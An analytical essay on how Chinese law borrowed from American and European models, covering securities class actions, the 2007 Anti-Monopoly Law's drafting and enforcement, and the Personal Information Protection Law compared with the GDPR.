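American and Chinese securities class actions differ mainly in who can start them. In the United States, an investor can file one without the government's permission. The investor's lawyers are usually paid only if they win, which gives them a reason to look for fraud that the regulator has missed. In China, only an official investor protection body can turn a case into an opt-out suit, and it chooses cases partly by their social impact. One such body, the China Securities Investor Services Center (CSISC), can handle only a few cases at a time.

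American investors filed 181 securities class actions in 2023, according to Caixin's *Why More Chinese Companies Are Getting Sued by Aggrieved Investors* (2025). By September 2025, there had been a total of four special representative actions in China. The second, against Essence Information Technology, ended in a settlement that paid more than 7,000 investors over 280 million yuan.

Taiwan also relies on an investor protection body, but it is unclear whether the CSISC was modeled on it. The Chambers guide says only that the Chinese requirement is "akin to" mechanisms in Germany and Taiwan. The founders studied Taiwanese law in the early 1990s, which makes borrowing plausible but does not show where the idea for the CSISC came from some two decades later.

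The Kangmei judgment also made five independent directors jointly liable for up to 369 million yuan, which an American court would be unlikely to do. In the United States, insurers usually pay such settlements, and independent directors seldom pay anything. Within about two weeks of the judgment, 43 independent directors had resigned from 39 Chinese companies. The Supreme People's Court responded in January 2022 with new defences for directors who had done their work carefully. Zhang thinks the court arguably borrowed these from the US Securities Act, which would mean that China adopted an American remedy before it adopted some of the American protections against it.

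### Convergence or control?

Zhang argues that Chinese corporate and securities law has kept moving toward American law even as relations between the two governments have worsened. One reason is that leading Chinese law schools favoured teachers with foreign training from the early 2000s, and some of those teachers' students now draft legislation. Another is that individuals hold more than 99 per cent of China's share-trading accounts. Officials worry about these investors' anger when they lose money, which makes American rules that protect shareholders attractive.

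In Zhang's account, politics is the main reason China adopted opt-out suits but rejected the American rule that shields directors from liability for honest business mistakes. Zhang also doubts that convergence with American law will continue if legal education becomes more political.

*Assessing China's Top-Down Securities Markets* (Allen and Shen, 2012) puts more weight on who controls the market. It found that the state tightly restricted access and used the exchanges mainly as an extra source of money for large state-owned enterprises. At the end of 2004, 64 per cent of listed companies' shares could not be traded on an exchange, which kept most of these companies in state hands. Reforms later made most of those shares tradable, but Allen and Shen doubted that the state would give up control of important industries.

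Howson (2014), in *'Quack Corporate Governance' as Traditional Chinese Medicine*, also describes a powerful state regulator, showing that the CSRC's binding rules had largely displaced ordinary company law for listed companies. American critics object when federal securities rules intrude on company law in this way. Howson considers this intrusion necessary and benign in China, because the people most able to exploit small shareholders there are often politically powerful insiders at state-controlled companies, whom the CSRC, itself part of the state, restrains.

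The STAR Market fits Allen and Shen's account better than Zhang's, and Zhang leaves the registration reform out of his case for convergence. However, the beneficiaries have changed since 2012, because the board was designed to attract innovative start-ups, many of them private. The state now uses its control over listings to promote technology as well as to finance its own enterprises. Shares with extra votes did come from the United States, but they too served Xi's aim of keeping such companies at home. The restrictions on these shares also fit Howson's description of a regulator that protects small shareholders through binding rules.

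The Kangmei case is better evidence for Zhang, because an American idea helped tens of thousands of investors recover money when they would probably have recovered nothing under the old procedure. But they depended on a state-backed body to choose their case, and most victims of fraud at other companies have had no such help.

The Kangmei case is a limited test of Howson's argument. Kangmei was a private company under Ma's control, so the judgment doesn't show that investor protection can restrain insiders backed by the state. A special action against a large state-owned enterprise would be a better test, but Caixin reports that local courts are particularly reluctant to accept cases against influential ones.

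## What did China take from European and American antitrust law?

Antitrust law, which much of the world calls competition law, stops companies from fixing prices together, abusing a dominant position or merging in ways that harm competition. China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which the NPC's Standing Committee passed on 30 August 2007, mostly follows the European Union's version. It also borrows from German, Japanese and American law, and some parts come from earlier Chinese law. The drafters had a harder choice than the founders of China's stock markets, who looked first to the United States, because the United States and the European Union both had mature antitrust systems and officials from both came to Beijing to discuss them.

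### Twenty years of drafting

In August 1987, the State Council's legal office set up a group to write rules on monopoly and unfair competition, and the group finished a draft the next year. According to Zheng's *Transplanting Antitrust in China* (2010), the government vetoed the draft after two agencies studied the market and concluded that monopoly problems were "neither typical nor widespread". The part on unfair competition became a separate law in 1993, and the part on monopoly returned to the legislative agenda in 1994.

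The agencies had reason to think an antitrust law was premature, because many Chinese industries had too many small producers. In 1996, China had 116 car assembly plants, of which only 18 made more than 10,000 cars a year. Some opponents of the law also drew on American arguments against antitrust. *The New Economic Constitution in China* (Jung and Hao, 2003) describes how the economist Zhang Wuchang sided with American critics who saw antitrust law as a pretext for government interference, which China already had too much of.

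Drafting was slow. Kuang (2016), in *Competition Policy and State-Owned Enterprises in Contemporary China*, dates the first two outlines to 1997 and 1998, and the first two consultation drafts to 2000 and 2002. Foreigners saw the text early, at symposiums the OECD helped to organise between 1997 and 1999, where participants went through the draft article by article. Jung and Hao count four drafts in 2001 and 2002 that went to Chinese and foreign experts.

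The work suddenly sped up in 2004, and researchers disagree about why. Kuang mainly credits China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Zheng points to a 2003 complaint against Tetra Pak, a Swedish packaging company. Chinese rivals said it made customers who bought its packaging machines buy its packaging material too. The State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC), a market regulator, investigated and reported in April 2004 that foreign companies were starting to monopolise Chinese markets. Its report covered seven kinds of product or business, including software, tyres and cameras.

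The Tetra Pak affair explains the timing better than WTO membership does. Membership did not oblige China to have an antitrust law, and more than two years passed between China's entry and the revival of the draft. But membership had taken away many of the tools China had used to protect its own companies, so officials had more reason to worry about a firm like Tetra Pak. The Ministry of Commerce, created in 2003, sent a draft to the State Council in 2004. The State Council approved a revised version in June 2006, and the Standing Committee discussed it at three sessions before passing it. The law took effect on 1 August 2008.

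### Who had the drafters' ear?

The evidence that the drafters studied foreign law is unusually good. *The New Chinese Anti-Monopoly Law* (Emch and Hao, 2007) cites a speech by Ma Xiuhong, a vice-minister of commerce, about the ministry's preparations since 2003. The ministry had taken part in more than 30 international conferences and meetings, organised over 10 trips to Europe, the United States and Japan, and translated about 30 foreign antitrust laws.

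Gerber (2008), in *Economics, Law & Institutions*, distinguishes two easily confused kinds of foreign influence on the drafters of China's antitrust law. One is the drafters' knowledge of foreign law and respect for it. The other is pressure, where a foreign institution asks for something and hints at a reward or a penalty.

The United States looked like the more likely model for China's antitrust law. Chinese officials seldom read any foreign language except English, and English-language material mostly described American law. The United States also had the longest experience of antitrust and the most court cases to learn from. American officials made many trips to Beijing, and the OECD generally favoured an American-style law.

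The drafters nevertheless chose a mainly European model, with particularly strong German influence. Gerber suggests several reasons. Chinese law already had many features of German and other European law, often acquired through Japan, so a European statute would fit better. The most influential Chinese expert, Wang Xiaoye of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had a doctorate in competition law from Germany and wrote about German law in Chinese. Some Chinese leaders also seem to have resisted American pressure because they objected to being pressured. China didn't need loans from international organisations, so foreigners had little to threaten it with.

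American officials wanted the law to concentrate on agreements between competitors. They urged China to minimise or drop its rules on the conduct of single dominant firms, and to weaken or drop its merger rules. The drafters kept both sets of rules, which is good evidence that they could reject American advice, although the Americans may have softened details in ways that the published texts don't reveal.

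Private American lawyers had a small influence on the wording of China's antitrust law that is easier to document. A 2002 draft listed the "prohibition of monopoly" among the law's purposes. The American Bar Association objected that a company may win a monopoly through better products and lower prices, and that the law should condemn only bad conduct. Kuang reports that the drafters accepted the suggestion and changed "monopoly" to "monopolistic conduct". The final law's first article uses the new wording. A ban on monopoly itself would have threatened any company that outgrew its rivals, along with most of China's big state-owned enterprises.

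### The law, clause by clause

Emch and Hao compared the new law with its European and German counterparts soon after its adoption. The table mostly follows their comparison.

| Chinese rule | Likely source | What differs in China |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on agreements that restrict competition, followed by a list of exemptions | EU treaty, now Article 101 | More exemptions, including one for protecting interests in foreign trade |
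| A ban on abusing a dominant position | EU treaty, now Article 102, and EU court decisions | The statute itself lists some abuses that in the EU come from court decisions |
| Presumptions of dominance based on market share | Germany | No guidance on how firms presumed dominant together can rebut the presumption |
| Advance notification and two-stage review of mergers | EU, with a similar system in the United States | The regulator must also consider the effect on national economic development |
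| Fines of 1 to 10 per cent of annual turnover | EU, which has the same ceiling | A minimum fine, where the European Commission has more freedom |
| Closing a case in return for a company's promises | EU | It is unclear whether a company that makes such promises can still be fined |
| Jurisdiction over conduct abroad that affects competition in China | Possibly Germany | No requirement that the effect be direct, substantial and foreseeable, as in US and EU law |

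The first row shows how closely the drafters followed the EU's reasoning as well as its wording. A Chinese official first asks whether an agreement restricts competition. If it does, the official asks whether it brings a benefit that the law recognises, such as better technology, and whether consumers share in that benefit. The EU test has the same steps in the same order, but it also requires that the restriction be indispensable to the benefit. China left out that condition, so a Chinese company can in principle defend an agreement that restricts competition more than the benefit requires.

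China's most distinctive borrowing is the German practice of presuming dominance from market share. Chinese law presumes that a company is dominant if it has at least half of the market. It presumes the same of two companies that together have two-thirds, and of three that together have three-quarters, but excludes any company with less than a tenth. If three companies have 40, 25 and 12 per cent, their combined share is 77 per cent, so the law presumes that all three are dominant, including the one with 12.

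EU law requires the regulator to prove more in such a case. It must show that the companies follow a common policy, that each can see whether the others are keeping to it, that they can punish one that doesn't, and that outside competitors or customers can't upset the arrangement. German law presumes dominance from market shares but lets the firms rebut this by proving that they really compete with one another. The Chinese law also allows a rebuttal but doesn't mention this defence. China adopted a foreign rule before it had worked out the protection that went with it, as it did with the liability of independent directors.

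Changes between drafts also suggest that China followed the EU. Some earlier versions of the Chinese law included a procedure for companies to notify the authorities of their agreements. The EU had such a system until 2004, when it began telling companies to judge for themselves whether their agreements were legal. China left the procedure out of its final law soon after, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared rule would be.

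Emch and Hao also cite books edited by Shang Ming, an official who later ran the Ministry of Commerce's antitrust bureau. One of China's exemptions covers agreements that serve the public interest, for example by saving energy or helping after a disaster. People involved in the drafting seem to have taken the idea from German law, even though they acknowledged that German authorities had barely used it.

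The source of some clauses is uncertain. The law lets regulators reduce or cancel the fine of a company that confesses to joining a cartel, which is an agreement between competitors to fix prices or share out the market. Zheng traces this leniency to the United States, while Kuang finds its equivalent in the EU. Both places had such programmes, and the drafters had studied both. Japan is the more likely source of the exemption for companies that agree to cut output in a recession. Zheng thinks it came from a section of Japan's antitrust law that Japan later abolished. The European Commission had also occasionally allowed such "crisis cartels", but never as a general rule.

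China's merger review had both Chinese and foreign predecessors. The Ministry of Commerce was already receiving notifications and reviewing foreign takeovers of Chinese companies under an earlier regulation. The new law replaced that system with one that also covered domestic mergers. It gave the ministry 30 days for an initial review, up to 90 more for a full investigation, and an extension of up to 60. The two stages resemble the EU's. American regulators can likewise extend a review by asking the companies for more information.

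### The Chinese parts

Chinese lawyers distinguish "economic monopolies", created by companies, from "administrative monopolies", created by officials. For example, officials in one province may keep out beer from a neighboring province, or a ministry may steer business to a company it used to run. Jung and Hao describe these practices as the most hotly debated monopoly problem in China at the time. They also call them a remnant of the planned economy, in which each state enterprise answered to both a ministry and a local government.

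China's antitrust law has eight provisions on government restrictions of competition. One forbids officials from forcing companies to restrict competition, and another from issuing rules that do so. EU law also limits how governments can restrict competition, though mostly through its rules on free trade between member countries. Emch and Hao find that the Chinese enforcement method largely copies China's 1993 law on unfair competition. The antitrust authority can't punish the officials and can only make a recommendation to the government body above them, which is supposed to correct them.

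The provision on state-owned enterprises, Article 7, has no obvious foreign source. It protects the lawful business of companies in state-controlled industries vital to the economy or national security, and in industries where the law grants exclusive rights, but bars those companies from using their position to harm consumers. Emch and Hao read it as a partial exemption and suspect that its awkward wording came from hard bargaining.

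Kuang's account supports that suspicion. The railway ministry and the civil aviation regulator argued that their industries were natural monopolies and should be exempt, while the transport ministry wanted to keep control of competition in its field. As late as June 2007, the draft gave precedence to any other law that governed competition in an industry. Legislators removed that clause before the final vote. The ministries got Article 7, but not a general exemption from the antitrust law for their industries.

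Bargaining also decided who would enforce the law. In its 2004 draft, the Ministry of Commerce named itself as the only enforcer, and other agencies objected. In the end the ministry handled mergers, the planning agency (NDRC) handled price-fixing and other conduct involving prices, and SAIC handled the rest. SAMR took over all three jobs in 2018. Neither the EU nor the United States offered a model for the original arrangement. Emch and Hao had already warned in 2007 that the agencies would fight over some cases and leave others to each other.

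### Did China shop around?

Most specialists who compared the texts emphasize the EU's influence on China's antitrust law. Emch and Hao call the law "largely inspired by EU competition law", and Kuang writes that its substance largely mirrors that of EU law. Zheng goes further and calls it largely a legal transplant "shaped in the mold of Western antitrust laws".

*Beyond Legal Transplant*, by Lei Wang and Ivo Krizic, explains China's borrowing mainly by China's own choices, which it describes as "shopping around." Svetiev and Wang write in *Competition Law Enforcement in China* that the country's antitrust law grew out of gradual changes in its own economic policy, whereas many developing countries adopted theirs because lenders such as the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund required them to.

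These accounts mostly concern different questions. Comparing the texts suggests that the EU is the most likely source of the clauses, while the drafting history shows that China chose among foreign models for itself. China turned down the main American requests, picked German presumptions over the EU's more demanding test, and kept an exemption that it knew Germany hardly used. It would have had little reason to do those things if it were merely accepting rules exported by the EU.

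"Shopping around" may suggest more careful comparison than took place. Gerber, writing as the law was being finished, found that few Chinese scholars had studied any foreign antitrust system in depth. Officials learned much of what they knew from foreign visitors who had their own interests, and they concentrated on current rules because those were easiest to find. Information about how the rules had worked in practice would have been more useful but was much harder to get. The EU offered a template that covered almost the whole field, and China looked elsewhere mostly for parts to add to it.

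### What became of the transplant?

Gerber predicted in 2008 that China's antitrust statute might look Western while its enforcement stayed distinctly Chinese. He reasoned that foreigners would read the text, while enforcement would affect state-owned enterprises and the officials connected to them.

The early merger cases fit this prediction. In *The Chinese Antitrust Paradox*, a 2023 follow-up to the earlier article, Zheng reports that all 22 mergers that the Ministry of Commerce had blocked or restricted by late 2012 involved at least one foreign company. Of the 750 notified mergers that the ministry cleared without conditions up to the end of 2013, only 57, or about 8 per cent, were purely domestic. Yet about 78 per cent of deals for companies in mainland China during those years had a mainland Chinese buyer. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because many of the domestic deals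 may have been too small to require notification.

The biggest state-owned enterprises stayed outside the merger review system. In 2015, the government merged China's only two manufacturers of locomotives and railway carriages. Zheng says neither this merger nor the others among companies owned by the central government went through antitrust review. There were 149 such companies when the law took effect and 98 at the end of 2022. Officials often defended the mergers as a way to reduce "vicious" competition, although merger law normally exists to protect competition.

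A borrowed exemption may even have provided an excuse for merging without review. Companies don't have to notify a merger within a single corporate group, since its members weren't competing. But the Chinese state owns all the central enterprises, so one could argue that any two of them belong to the same group. Emch and Hao thought this reading unlikely, because the state isn't a business in the law's sense. The Ministry of Commerce also officially held that state-owned companies had to notify. Zheng's first article described the question as open. In any case, the mergers went ahead without review.

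Foreign buyers had a different experience. In 2009, the ministry blocked Coca-Cola's purchase of Huiyuan, a Chinese juice maker, although Zheng says the companies' businesses didn't overlap. Many observers thought the ministry wanted to protect a famous Chinese brand. The American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up its purchase of NXP, a Dutch rival, in July 2018 after waiting more than 20 months for Chinese approval. The law's deadlines add up to 180 days, but the regulator can extend a review by asking companies to withdraw their notification and resubmit it. From 2016 to 2020, reviews took 24 days on average, but those in which the regulator intervened averaged 276.

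Zheng argues that Western antitrust law assumes an economy that China didn't have. Its rules on dominance are mainly useful against a company that drives out its rivals. The government already keeps rivals away from a state-owned monopoly, so the monopoly is more likely to overcharge its customers. In some of the first lawsuits under China's antitrust law, customers complained about a state bank's account fees and a state phone company's monthly charges.

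This argument is slightly unfair to the statute. Like EU law, China's law lists excessive pricing as an abuse, so regulators could have used it against those companies. But it couldn't create competitors for them, and Zheng is right that breaking up the monopolies or letting in new firms would have done more. The government had tried both before 2008 and then largely stopped.

Cartel enforcement also depended on economic policy. While many industries had more factories than they needed, officials had a reason to tolerate price-fixing that kept weak companies alive. The NDRC's best-known early cases punished foreign makers of display panels and car parts for cartels that other countries had already penalised. When the government later decided to shrink the overbuilt industries, enforcing the European-style ban on price-fixing served that policy, though the ban itself hadn't changed. In 2017,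 the NDRC investigated 16 price-fixing cases in domestic industries, including one against 23 power companies and a trade association in Shanxi province.

China's courts sometimes followed a different foreign approach from its regulators. Chinese law bans manufacturers from setting the minimum price at which shops resell their goods. In June 2007, just before the law was passed, the US Supreme Court ruled that American courts must weigh the good and bad effects of such agreements instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Chinese drafters knew of the change. EU law continued to treat the practice as a serious restriction regardless of the companies' market share.

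In a 2013 case against Johnson & Johnson, a Shanghai court required proof that the agreement had harmed competition, much as an American court would. Chinese regulators continued to punish such agreements without that proof. The Supreme People's Court accepted both approaches in a judgment of December 2018. It held that private plaintiffs would have to address evidence of the effects, but that regulators didn't need to prove harm, because requiring them to do so would make enforcement too expensive at China's stage of development. Zheng criticises the result as a departure from Western practice, but the rule for regulators is fairly close to the EU's position as Emch and Hao describe it.

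### Alibaba and the platforms

The imported rules suited China's internet companies better. These companies were private, had grown up in industries without a state-owned incumbent, and competed hard with each other. In the first private antitrust suit to reach the Supreme People's Court, decided in 2014, the antivirus company Qihoo 360 accused Tencent of bundling its own antivirus program with its messaging software, QQ, and stopping QQ users from using Qihoo's services. European and American lawyers would recognise this sort of exclusion. Qihoo lost, but the judges weighed detailed economic evidence from both sides.

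Regulators were slower to act. SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms in November 2020, and the State Council's anti-monopoly committee issued the final version on 7 February 2021. The guidelines explain how to apply the 2007 law to platforms, so they keep its European categories of agreement, dominance and merger.

In April 2021, SAMR fined Alibaba for preventing merchants on its shopping platforms from also selling on rival ones. The fine was 4 per cent of the company's domestic sales in 2019:

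fine = 4% × about 455 billion yuan = about 18.2 billion yuan

Alibaba's fine was about $2.75 billion, a record for China. The law allowed 1 to 10 per cent of sales, or roughly 4.6 to 45.5 billion yuan, so SAMR stayed in the lower half of the range. In 2015, the NDRC had fined Qualcomm 8 per cent of its Chinese sales, or about 6 billion yuan, for abusing its position in patent licensing and chips. Alibaba paid about three times as much, at half the rate. Two cases aren't enough to show that regulators treated a Chinese company more leniently, because the law also requires them to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence.

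The legal basis of the Alibaba case was European in form. The regulator first has to show that a company is dominant in a defined market. It then has to show conduct on the law's list of abuses, which includes making customers deal only with the dominant company. That conduct is an abuse only if it is "without justification", and EU courts had developed the same defence. In their 2007 judgment against British Airways, which had paid travel agents bonuses for selling more of its tickets, they considered whether the airline could justify the scheme economically. British Airways rewarded agents for loyalty, while Alibaba kept merchants off other platforms, but the concern in both cases was that a dominant company was closing off its rivals' route to customers.

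The timing of the crackdown is harder to explain by law alone. The ban on exclusive dealing had been in force since 2008, but the crackdown began only in November 2020. Zheng says such abuses were widespread in the industry and enforcement was "long overdue". As with cartels, the regulator began enforcing an existing rule when the government's priorities changed.

Before the crackdown, internet companies had been moving into banking and other businesses that state-owned enterprises dominated. Zheng sees a risk that weakening Alibaba, while it could help smaller shopping platforms and their merchants, could also protect state banks from a competitor. A rule taken from Europe to keep markets open could therefore also help limit competition in some of them. The case against Alibaba doesn't depend on this effect, because stopping merchants from using rival platforms can harm competition whoever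 owns the banks.

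## Is China's personal data law a copy of Europe's?

The NPC's Standing Committee passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. The law closely follows the EU's GDPR on companies' duties to the people whose data they use, so the EU provided the main template, as it had for antitrust law. The two laws differ most where the Chinese state has its own interests, above all on sending data abroad. Chinese scholars had also started work on the subject in 2003, thirteen years before the EU adopted the GDPR, and by 2021 China already had a good deal of domestic data law.

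### From the first study to the final law

In 2003, a State Council office asked the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to study how China should protect personal data. Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar there, led the team. According to DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020), the team studied the laws of the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The team finished a draft law in 2005.

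Europe's law at the time was the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR later replaced. In DigiChina's interview *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), Zhou recalled that the directive's influence had strengthened the case for a Chinese law. Li and Chen found in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists* (2024) that Zhou's draft resembled the directive in its principles, individual rights and legal grounds for using data. Unlike the directive, the draft had separate rules for government and for companies.

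The draft stalled after a government reorganisation in 2008, which Zhou blames for handing the work to a ministry bureau with less drive. Zhou adds that data misuse was not yet an everyday problem. Meanwhile, China wrote rules for one field at a time. It amended its criminal law in 2009 and its consumer law in 2013, then passed a Cybersecurity Law in 2016 that allowed companies to collect and use personal data only with consent. Public anger was also growing. Zhou gives the example of Xu Yuyu, a girl from a poor family who had just won a college place. Fraudsters used her personal information to steal her tuition money, and she died from the stress.

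China also had a voluntary national standard, the Personal Information Security Specification. Lee (2021), in *Personal Data, Global Effects*, dates it to May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, and describes it as the main reference for Chinese regulators in the following years. The GDPR was a reference for both this standard and the later law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law*. The standard makes it hard to classify some of the law's rules as domestic or European in origin. For example, the standard required parental consent for collecting the data of children under 14 before the law did, and the GDPR has a similar rule, so the law's version has a domestic precedent that may itself have come from Europe.

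Official drafting began in 2018 under the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission and the Party's cyberspace office, which is the same organisation as the CAC. The drafters could draw on two more drafts from outside the official process. The legislator Wu Xiaoling led one, from 2017, which showed clear GDPR influence. The law professor Zhang Xinbao led the other, from 2019, but many of its new mechanisms did not reach the final text. The Standing Committee considered the official draft three times between October 2020 and August 2021, and the law took effect that November.

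### What officials said about foreign law

Liu Junchen, a deputy director of the commission, presented the first draft to legislators. In the official explanation, he said the drafters had combined China's own conditions with international experience, much as the Party's 2014 formula requires. He said more than 140 countries and regions had data protection laws, and he listed the OECD, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and the EU as bodies that had issued rules since the 1970s, but he did not name the GDPR.

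Liu said the drafters had followed the practice of other countries and regions in applying the law to companies abroad. In August 2021, a legislative committee said that some Standing Committee members, government departments, experts and members of the public had suggested borrowing the right to data portability from foreign legislation. This right lets people move their data from one company to another.

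These statements connect foreign law to particular provisions, but they don't identify the country. Li and Chen largely identify the source of the provisions on the law's reach abroad. In 2012, the European Commission first proposed covering foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The Chinese draft of 2020 used almost the same two tests, and Li and Chen found nothing like them in earlier Chinese legislation. The drafters could have taken the tests from another country's law that had copied the GDPR, but the original source is almost certainly European.

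According to the same records, other provisions drew on Chinese law. The committee used China's Civil Code as the basis for the rule that a company must pay damages unless it can prove it was not at fault. Legislators and experts also cited the code's protection of a dead person's name and reputation when they proposed a rule on the data of the dead.

The Chinese law firm Han Kun wrote in October 2020 that the draft had drawn on the GDPR and other foreign laws for its territorial reach, fines, legal bases for processing data and definition of personal information. Earlier Chinese laws covered information that could identify someone. The new law, like the GDPR, covers any information related to an identified or identifiable person. Once a shop knows who a customer is, the customer's purchase history counts as personal information, even if the history alone would not identify anyone.

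### Six points of comparison

| Point | GDPR | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Reach abroad | Foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour | The same two activities aimed at people in China, plus any that other laws or administrative regulations add |
| Legal bases for using data | Consent and several alternatives, including a company's "legitimate interests" | Consent and five specific alternatives, plus any that other laws or administrative regulations add; no "legitimate interests" |
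| Individual rights | Access, correction, deletion and portability, among others | Much the same list, plus rights for close relatives after a person's death |
| Automated decisions | A right not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone | A right to refuse such decisions and demand an explanation, plus a ban on unreasonable price differences |
| Maximum fine | 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover |
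| State bodies | Mostly the same rules as companies, enforced by independent authorities | Mostly the same rules as companies, enforced by government departments |

Without a "legitimate interests" basis, companies in China have less discretion over how they use personal data than companies in the EU. An EU bank can decide that its interest in screening payments for fraud outweighs the customer's interest in privacy, and defend that judgement if a regulator challenges it. A Chinese bank has to find a purpose on the statutory list or ask for consent. Companies had long lobbied for a broader basis. In August 2021, legislators added a narrow one for managing staff, then restricted it two days later to what lawful workplace rules and collective contracts require. The State Council can add more bases by regulation, so the government has some of the discretion that the GDPR gives to companies.

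The rights look similar, but the Chinese versions are less detailed. Portability, for instance, applies only under conditions that the CAC sets. Li and Chen found that the CAC had offered little guidance on individual rights, leaving local courts to interpret them. The courts have sometimes looked to European experience.

The ban on unreasonable price differences, part of the rule on automated decisions, has a clear domestic origin and no equivalent clause in the GDPR. Chinese consumers had complained that apps used their data to charge loyal customers more, a practice known as "big data killing the familiar". Standing Committee members, government departments and the public asked for a rule against it, and legislators added the ban to the third draft.

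China can fine a company up to 5% of its turnover, compared with 4% in the EU. However, the Chinese law does not specify whether turnover includes sales abroad, so a multinational's maximum fine might be much lower in China. The largest early penalty, a fine of about $1.2 billion against the taxi app Didi in 2022, was based only partly on this law.

The GDPR and the Chinese law both apply to government bodies. Chinese agencies must stay within their legal powers and tell people how their data is used, unless secrecy rules apply or telling them would obstruct official work. Li and Chen consider these rules fairly close to the GDPR's on paper. Enforcement is very different. EU law guarantees that data protection authorities are independent, whereas the CAC belongs to the same state and Party system as many of the bodies it oversees. If a Chinese agency breaks the law, a higher body or the regulator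 can order it to stop, and the officials responsible face discipline, but the law provides no fine for the agency. China's antitrust law is similarly weak on government bodies.

### Data exports and large platforms

The law's biggest addition is data localisation, a duty to store data inside the country. It applies to state bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and any company that handles data on more people than a threshold set by the CAC. These companies must generally pass a CAC security assessment before sending personal data abroad. The assessment covers national security and the public interest as well as the individual's rights.

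Localisation has a clear domestic precedent in the Cybersecurity Law, which already required critical infrastructure operators to keep personal data in China. The new law extended this duty to other large holders of data. In May 2021, the US-China Business Council, which represented more than 240 companies, asked the NPC to remove the requirement, saying it was inconsistent with the GDPR and Californian law, but legislators kept it. Zhou defended localisation as a symptom of distrust between countries, noting that the EU had struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States.

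Smaller companies have two other ways to export data, both similar to European ones. They can sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient or be certified by an approved body. With either method, a company that relies on consent as the basis for the transfer must also get separate consent from each person. In the EU, explicit consent can sometimes justify a transfer by itself.

China's law omits the EU's "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission declares that another country protects data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The Future of Privacy Forum links the omission to influential Chinese academics who saw the European and American systems as exclusive blocs. China instead added a blacklist of foreign organisations that harm Chinese citizens' data rights or China's national security, and a power to retaliate against countries that discriminate against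 China over data protection.

The law also puts special duties on very large platforms, which must set up an independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, to supervise how they handle personal data. They must also publish regular reports and stop serving merchants or apps that seriously break the law. Legislators added these duties in April 2021, when the EU was also preparing rules for large platforms. Zhou called the Chinese version a "gatekeeper" rule, a term the EU was also using. But the legislative report says only that government departments and experts suggested the duties. The timing and the shared term make European influence plausible, but they don't show that anyone copied a European clause.

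### Does the Brussels effect explain the law?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", calls it *de facto* when companies follow EU rules outside the EU and *de jure* when foreign governments adopt similar laws. Bradford suggests that governments adopt laws like the GDPR because they want data to flow freely from the EU, because their big companies already comply with the GDPR, or because they regard it as the gold standard.

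Li and Chen argue that none of these reasons fits China well:

- Free data flows: China had no realistic chance of an adequacy decision. EU judges had twice rejected such decisions for the United States, partly over government access to data, and China's surveillance is extensive.
- Company pressure: Google and Facebook had largely left the Chinese market, and the state kept Chinese technology companies under tight control.
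- Prestige: Chinese leaders insist on "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own part of the internet. Li and Chen think this makes it unlikely that they looked up to a European model.

The argument about free data flows is the most convincing. Li and Chen also point out that the EU's surplus with China in information services was only 2.7 million euros in 2021, but a surplus can be small even when there is a lot of trade in both directions.

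Their case against company pressure as an explanation is weaker. The US-China Business Council lobbied for a law closer to international practice, though it did not get what it wanted on data localisation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that privacy professionals advised the legislators, drawing partly on their experience of applying the GDPR. This is a mild form of the mechanism Bradford describes, because multinationals had trained people to follow the European rules and some of those people then helped to write the Chinese ones.

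Prestige could also have mattered. A government that rejects Europe's political ideas can still use European regulation to show citizens and foreign businesses that its own new law is serious. Li and Chen accept that the GDPR's political appeal and technical maturity helped the Chinese drafters. They object mainly to the idea that the EU was the driving force.

### Transplant, third way or gravity assist?

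Li and Chen instead compare the GDPR's influence to a "gravity assist", in which a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity to gain speed or change direction without going into orbit around it. In their account, the GDPR gave China's drafters tested concepts and a respectable model, which helped them finish a comprehensive law faster while China kept to its own course. China's criminal, consumer, civil and cybersecurity laws had already pushed its approach in various directions, and Li and Chen expect cyber sovereignty to determine where it ends up.

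Voss and Pernot-Leplay (2023), in *Navigating Stricter Data Privacy Rules for Cross-Border Data Transfers With China*, come closer to describing a plain transplant. They say China's early rules were light and industry-specific, much like American ones. As privacy abuses threatened to cause unrest, China began transplanting "certain rules and concepts from the EU". In their account the borrowing was partial, because the state-led security assessment is a Chinese feature that neither the EU nor the United States has.

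Lee reads the draft law as a "third way" between the American approach, which has different rules for different industries, and the EU's comprehensive one. This describes the law's mixture of consumer privacy and national security well. But the law covers the whole economy, as the GDPR does, and its strictest rules on exporting data come from China's Cybersecurity Law, so it isn't halfway between the two systems. Zhou himself was unsure that a distinct "China model" existed.

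Overall, the comparison supports Li and Chen's "gravity assist" account. Treating the law as a transplant explains its definition of personal information and its reach abroad, but not why the drafters kept data localisation and left out independent regulators. The gravity assist account allows for both the borrowing and these departures. It is less convincing about the drafters' motives, because Li and Chen infer much of the strategy from the finished text and acknowledge that they had limited access to legislative documents. Drafters who liked the European consent rules but had no power to weaken the security rules could have produced a very similar law.

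### How the export rules have changed

The CAC issued detailed rules for security assessments in 2022, then loosened the system on 22 March 2024. Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* noted that the announcement came on the eve of a government forum for foreign business leaders. The new rules let companies export more data before needing an assessment or another procedure, according to Thailand Business News' *China implements new regulations to streamline cross-border data transfers*. They also exempted some transfers for international trade, staff management and emergencies.

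Free-trade zones can now write "negative lists" of the data that still requires a procedure before export, and companies in the zone can export the rest without one. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* gives the example of a medical device maker in Beijing that sends the data of 30,000 research subjects abroad for clinical trials. The company previously needed a security assessment because the data was sensitive and covered more than 10,000 people. Under Beijing's expanded list, it can use a standard contract and file it with the local regulator. China Briefing reported that Shanghai widened its system considerably in April 2026.

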